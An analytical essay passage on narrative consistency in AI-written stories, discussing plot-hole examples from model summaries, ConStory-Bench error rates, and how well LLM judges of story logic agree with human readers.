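In a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prince learns that a dragon "is sleeping for a year". The prince escapes with the Flower Queen's daughter, and the dragon tries to chase them. In the original tale, the dragon's brothers wake him up, but the summary leaves this out. Ahuja and colleagues call the result a clear contradiction, though it depends on two unstated assumptions:

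1. The dragon is sleeping for a year. (stated)
2. The year isn't over when the couple escape. (unstated)
3. Nothing wakes the dragon early. (unstated)
4. So the dragon is asleep when they escape.
5. The dragon discovers their escape and tries to chase them. (stated)

Most readers would probably drop line 3 and assume that something woke him. The verifier had instructions to reject any error that a reader could easily explain without contradicting the story, so it arguably should have rejected this one.

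GPT-4o-mini's summary of a different tale has an omission that is harder for readers to fill in. A merchant sells a cat for a hundred dollars, then sells it in another country for two hundred and in a third for three hundred. The original explains that the cat came back to the ship after every sale, but the summary leaves this out. Readers know that people can't sell what they no longer own, and they have little reason to guess that this cat keeps returning.

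The detector also flagged a summary set in Orkney for suddenly mentioning a Countess Helga as one of the plotters. But the summary has already mentioned "the Countesses", and Harold's "mother and aunt" have warned him about a poisoned waistcoat. The aunt is Countess Fraukirk, so a reader can work out that Helga is his mother. The detector's explanation also quotes the words "The two women", which don't appear in the summary.

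### A talking horse in the suburbs

One of the retellings has a different problem. Tom, a farmer in "a quiet suburban neighborhood", turns his old horse, Charlie, out. A fox knocks on Tom's door to say Charlie is hurt, and Charlie later tells Tom that he deserves better. Tom apologises and doesn't seem surprised that his horse can talk.

The plot has all the events it needs, but the model changed the setting from a fairy tale to a modern suburb and kept behaviour that made sense only in the fairy tale. Genre convention allows animals in fairy tales to talk and people to answer them, whereas readers of a story set in a modern suburb normally assume that horses can't talk and that a man would be astonished if one did.

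The story also violated its instructions, which specified a world without magic where animals normally don't talk. Readers don't see those instructions, so they might take the story for a modern fable. In the Paddington Bear stories, for example, a bear talks to people all over London and few of them are surprised.

Ahuja and colleagues call Tom's lack of surprise a plot hole. Their detector's weaker explanation was that the story had already established that animals can't talk, since Charlie doesn't answer when Tom first speaks to him. In another retelling, the detector didn't flag a newspaper for talking in a modern city. It flagged only that the newspaper had caught fire earlier and should have burned up.

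A retelling of a Japanese legend shows more clearly what happens when a story's background changes. In the original, a magic sword lies in a shrine, and the hero who later carries it is an emperor's son, so readers can believe that he was able to take it. The retelling replaces the shrine with a company's secure vault and the prince with the founder of a technology start-up. The founder still turns up with the sword, but his position no longer explains how he got it. The company could have lent it to him, so the story lacks an explanation but does not strictly contradict itself.

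### Errors in longer stories

*Lost in Stories* introduces ConStory-Bench, a test with 2,000 prompts for stories of about 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a basic situation, and others provide an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an end to connect. The paper's o4-mini checker counts the errors. The table gives results for some of the main models, nearly all from 2025.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
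|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 5,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,900 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,700 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,800 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,200 |
| Kimi K2 (September version) | 1.30 | 3,200 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,400 |

GPT-5's score amounts to one reported error in about 90,000 words, the length of a novel. But those words are spread across many separate stories, and someone writing a real novel has far more earlier facts to contradict. Most of the other models wrote much less than the prompts asked for, so they had fewer facts to keep consistent.

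The choice of checker probably matters a lot too. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check 20,000-word novels by their own system, and it flagged nearly two contradictions per 10,000 words, a higher rate than for all but one of the models in the table. Their novels were longer and came from a different system, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

### Which errors need background knowledge?

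The checker sorts errors into 19 types. The table below regroups them by what a reader needs in order to notice them.

| What the reader needs | Types of error |
|---|---|
| The text, simple arithmetic and the assumption that things stay the same | Durations, being in two places at once, memories, changing skills, stated rules of the world, geography, appearance, names, quantities |
| Knowledge of nature, history or how people behave | Dates and seasons, causes and effects, what a character could know, social norms, forgotten abilities |
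| Expectations about plots | Effects without a cause, abandoned storylines |
| Expectations about style | Point of view, tone, writing style |

The groups overlap. Two dates can contradict each other outright, but the checker's example of a clash between dates and seasons is heavy snow on the same day as a scorching July afternoon. A reader has to know what July is like in that part of the world to see the problem.

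The clearest example of an implicit contradiction in *Lost in Stories* is Lady Emily, who takes out her iPhone in Victorian London to send a text message. The passage doesn't mention when the iPhone was invented, so the reader has to know that it came much later. This example doesn't fit any of the types that deal with the story's world, which cover explicitly stated rules, social norms and geography. The closest type is the one for characters who know too much, because its instructions mention modern ideas in historical settings. But the problem is what Lady Emily owns, so a checker that followed the definitions strictly might not report it.

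More than half of the errors reported for GPT-5 were about appearance, names and quantities, which are all in the table's first row. Its score therefore mainly reflects how consistent it is with what it has already written, and is weak evidence of how it uses background knowledge.

### Reported contradictions that may be consistent

Another of the printed examples seems to contain no error. In it, John went to the cinema yesterday. This morning he told his colleagues about "last night's movie" and said the evening show was crowded. All of this is consistent if he went yesterday evening. A reader could find a contradiction only by assuming that he went during the day, which nothing in the passage suggests.

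At least two of the five contradictions printed as examples of what the checker can find are also doubtful. In one story, the narrator has been hitching rides since the age of twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later tells someone that it has been about six years. The checker took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but someone who started around 1990 would have been doing it for six years in 1996.

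In the other, the narrator plays music beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, then recalls a night when the opera house was "alive with anticipation". The checker reported that the building couldn't be both a ruin and in use. A reader who knows that buildings fall into ruin would place that night in the past. The checker seems to have reported an error because it didn't use this background knowledge.

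The checker did well on planted errors. A model wrote 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, and the checker found 55 per cent of the errors. Of the errors it reported, 88 per cent were planted. Two professional web novelists found only 14 or 17 per cent, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. But they earned a dollar a story and read all 200 in two days, so their results aren't a good measure of what careful readers can do.

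These stories also had five planted errors each. When errors are rare, a larger share of a checker's warnings are false, as in the magazine example. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared ConStory-Bench's automatic judge with human readers on 36 generated stories without planted errors. The judge reported eight errors, counting each type once per story. The readers confirmed four of them and found one that the judge had missed.

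Eight reports are too few for a precise estimate, but the fall from 88 to 50 per cent fits this pattern. The judge still agreed with people about which of the three writing systems was worst. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of 1,056 stories, in which models agreed well with people when ranking story-writing systems but much less well when rating individual stories.

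Judging the logic of a story seems especially hard. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three models and three people rated 200 retold stories on four criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the models' agreement with people about logic was −0.05, 0.24 and 0.34. Each model agreed with people least on this criterion. Agreement among the people averaged only 0.40 across the criteria, so the models aren't the only source of the disagreement.

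### How did Dallas leave the bridge?

A judge also needs a rule for how much a story may leave out. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, faced this problem with interactive stories based on 100 film synopses. One model narrates, while another plays a character and tries to break the story. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each of the narrator's replies with a list of established facts and plot requirements. The story ends at the first confirmed conflict, when the narrator has met all the plot's goals, or after 100 turns, whichever comes first.

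GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did best of the models, but only 42 per cent of its stories lasted 20 turns. Depending on the narrator, between 40 and 68 per cent of stories contradicted an established fact. The hostile player was only part of the reason. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but 56 per cent of them still contradicted a fact, compared with 60 per cent with the hostile player. A human author wrote 100 turns of the *Iron Man* story without a conflict, though this was one person and one film.

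The lists of facts average about 17 entries and include facts a storyteller would hardly think to mention. The list for *Iron Man*, for example, includes the facts that Tony Stark starts with no electromagnet in his chest and hasn't begun to build his armour. If the player says he is flying away in the armour and the narrator accepts this, the judge can find the contradiction by checking the list. The judge's work is easier because someone has already written down the relevant background.

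But a list doesn't settle when a fact has stopped being true. The judge's instructions require the narrator's reply to establish any change. A second check must then overturn any objection that depends only on "missing bridge detail", meaning a bridging assumption that the narrator left out. These two rules can conflict. In a story based on *Alien*, Captain Dallas is on the ship's bridge, and then the narrator writes that he is no longer there but standing in a doorway. Ma and colleagues count this as a contradiction because nothing explains how he moved, though most readers would assume that he walked.

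Human experts reviewed 100 of the final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four. All four were reports of a contradicted fact, in borderline cases where something had changed or a character had learned something. However, the experts were reviewing the judge's decisions and might have reached different ones if they had read the stories afresh.

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule in a similar test of 12 models, including GPT-5.6-sol. A new passage counts as inconsistent only if it conflicts with something the story has stated or that unavoidably follows from it, and neither states nor clearly implies a change that would reconcile them. Missing information doesn't count, so Dallas could probably leave the bridge without an explanation. The majority vote of three model judges agreed with human readers about 86 per cent of the time on 120 stories.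 Among the older Qwen2.5 models, larger ones kept their stories going for longer but didn't reliably contradict themselves less.

The word "unavoidably" also excludes most contradictions that depend on defaults. Blossom near Flanders is unlikely in late October but not impossible, and Chen and colleagues treat plausibility separately. Under their rule, a story in which the refugees walk beneath blooming branches would still count as consistent.
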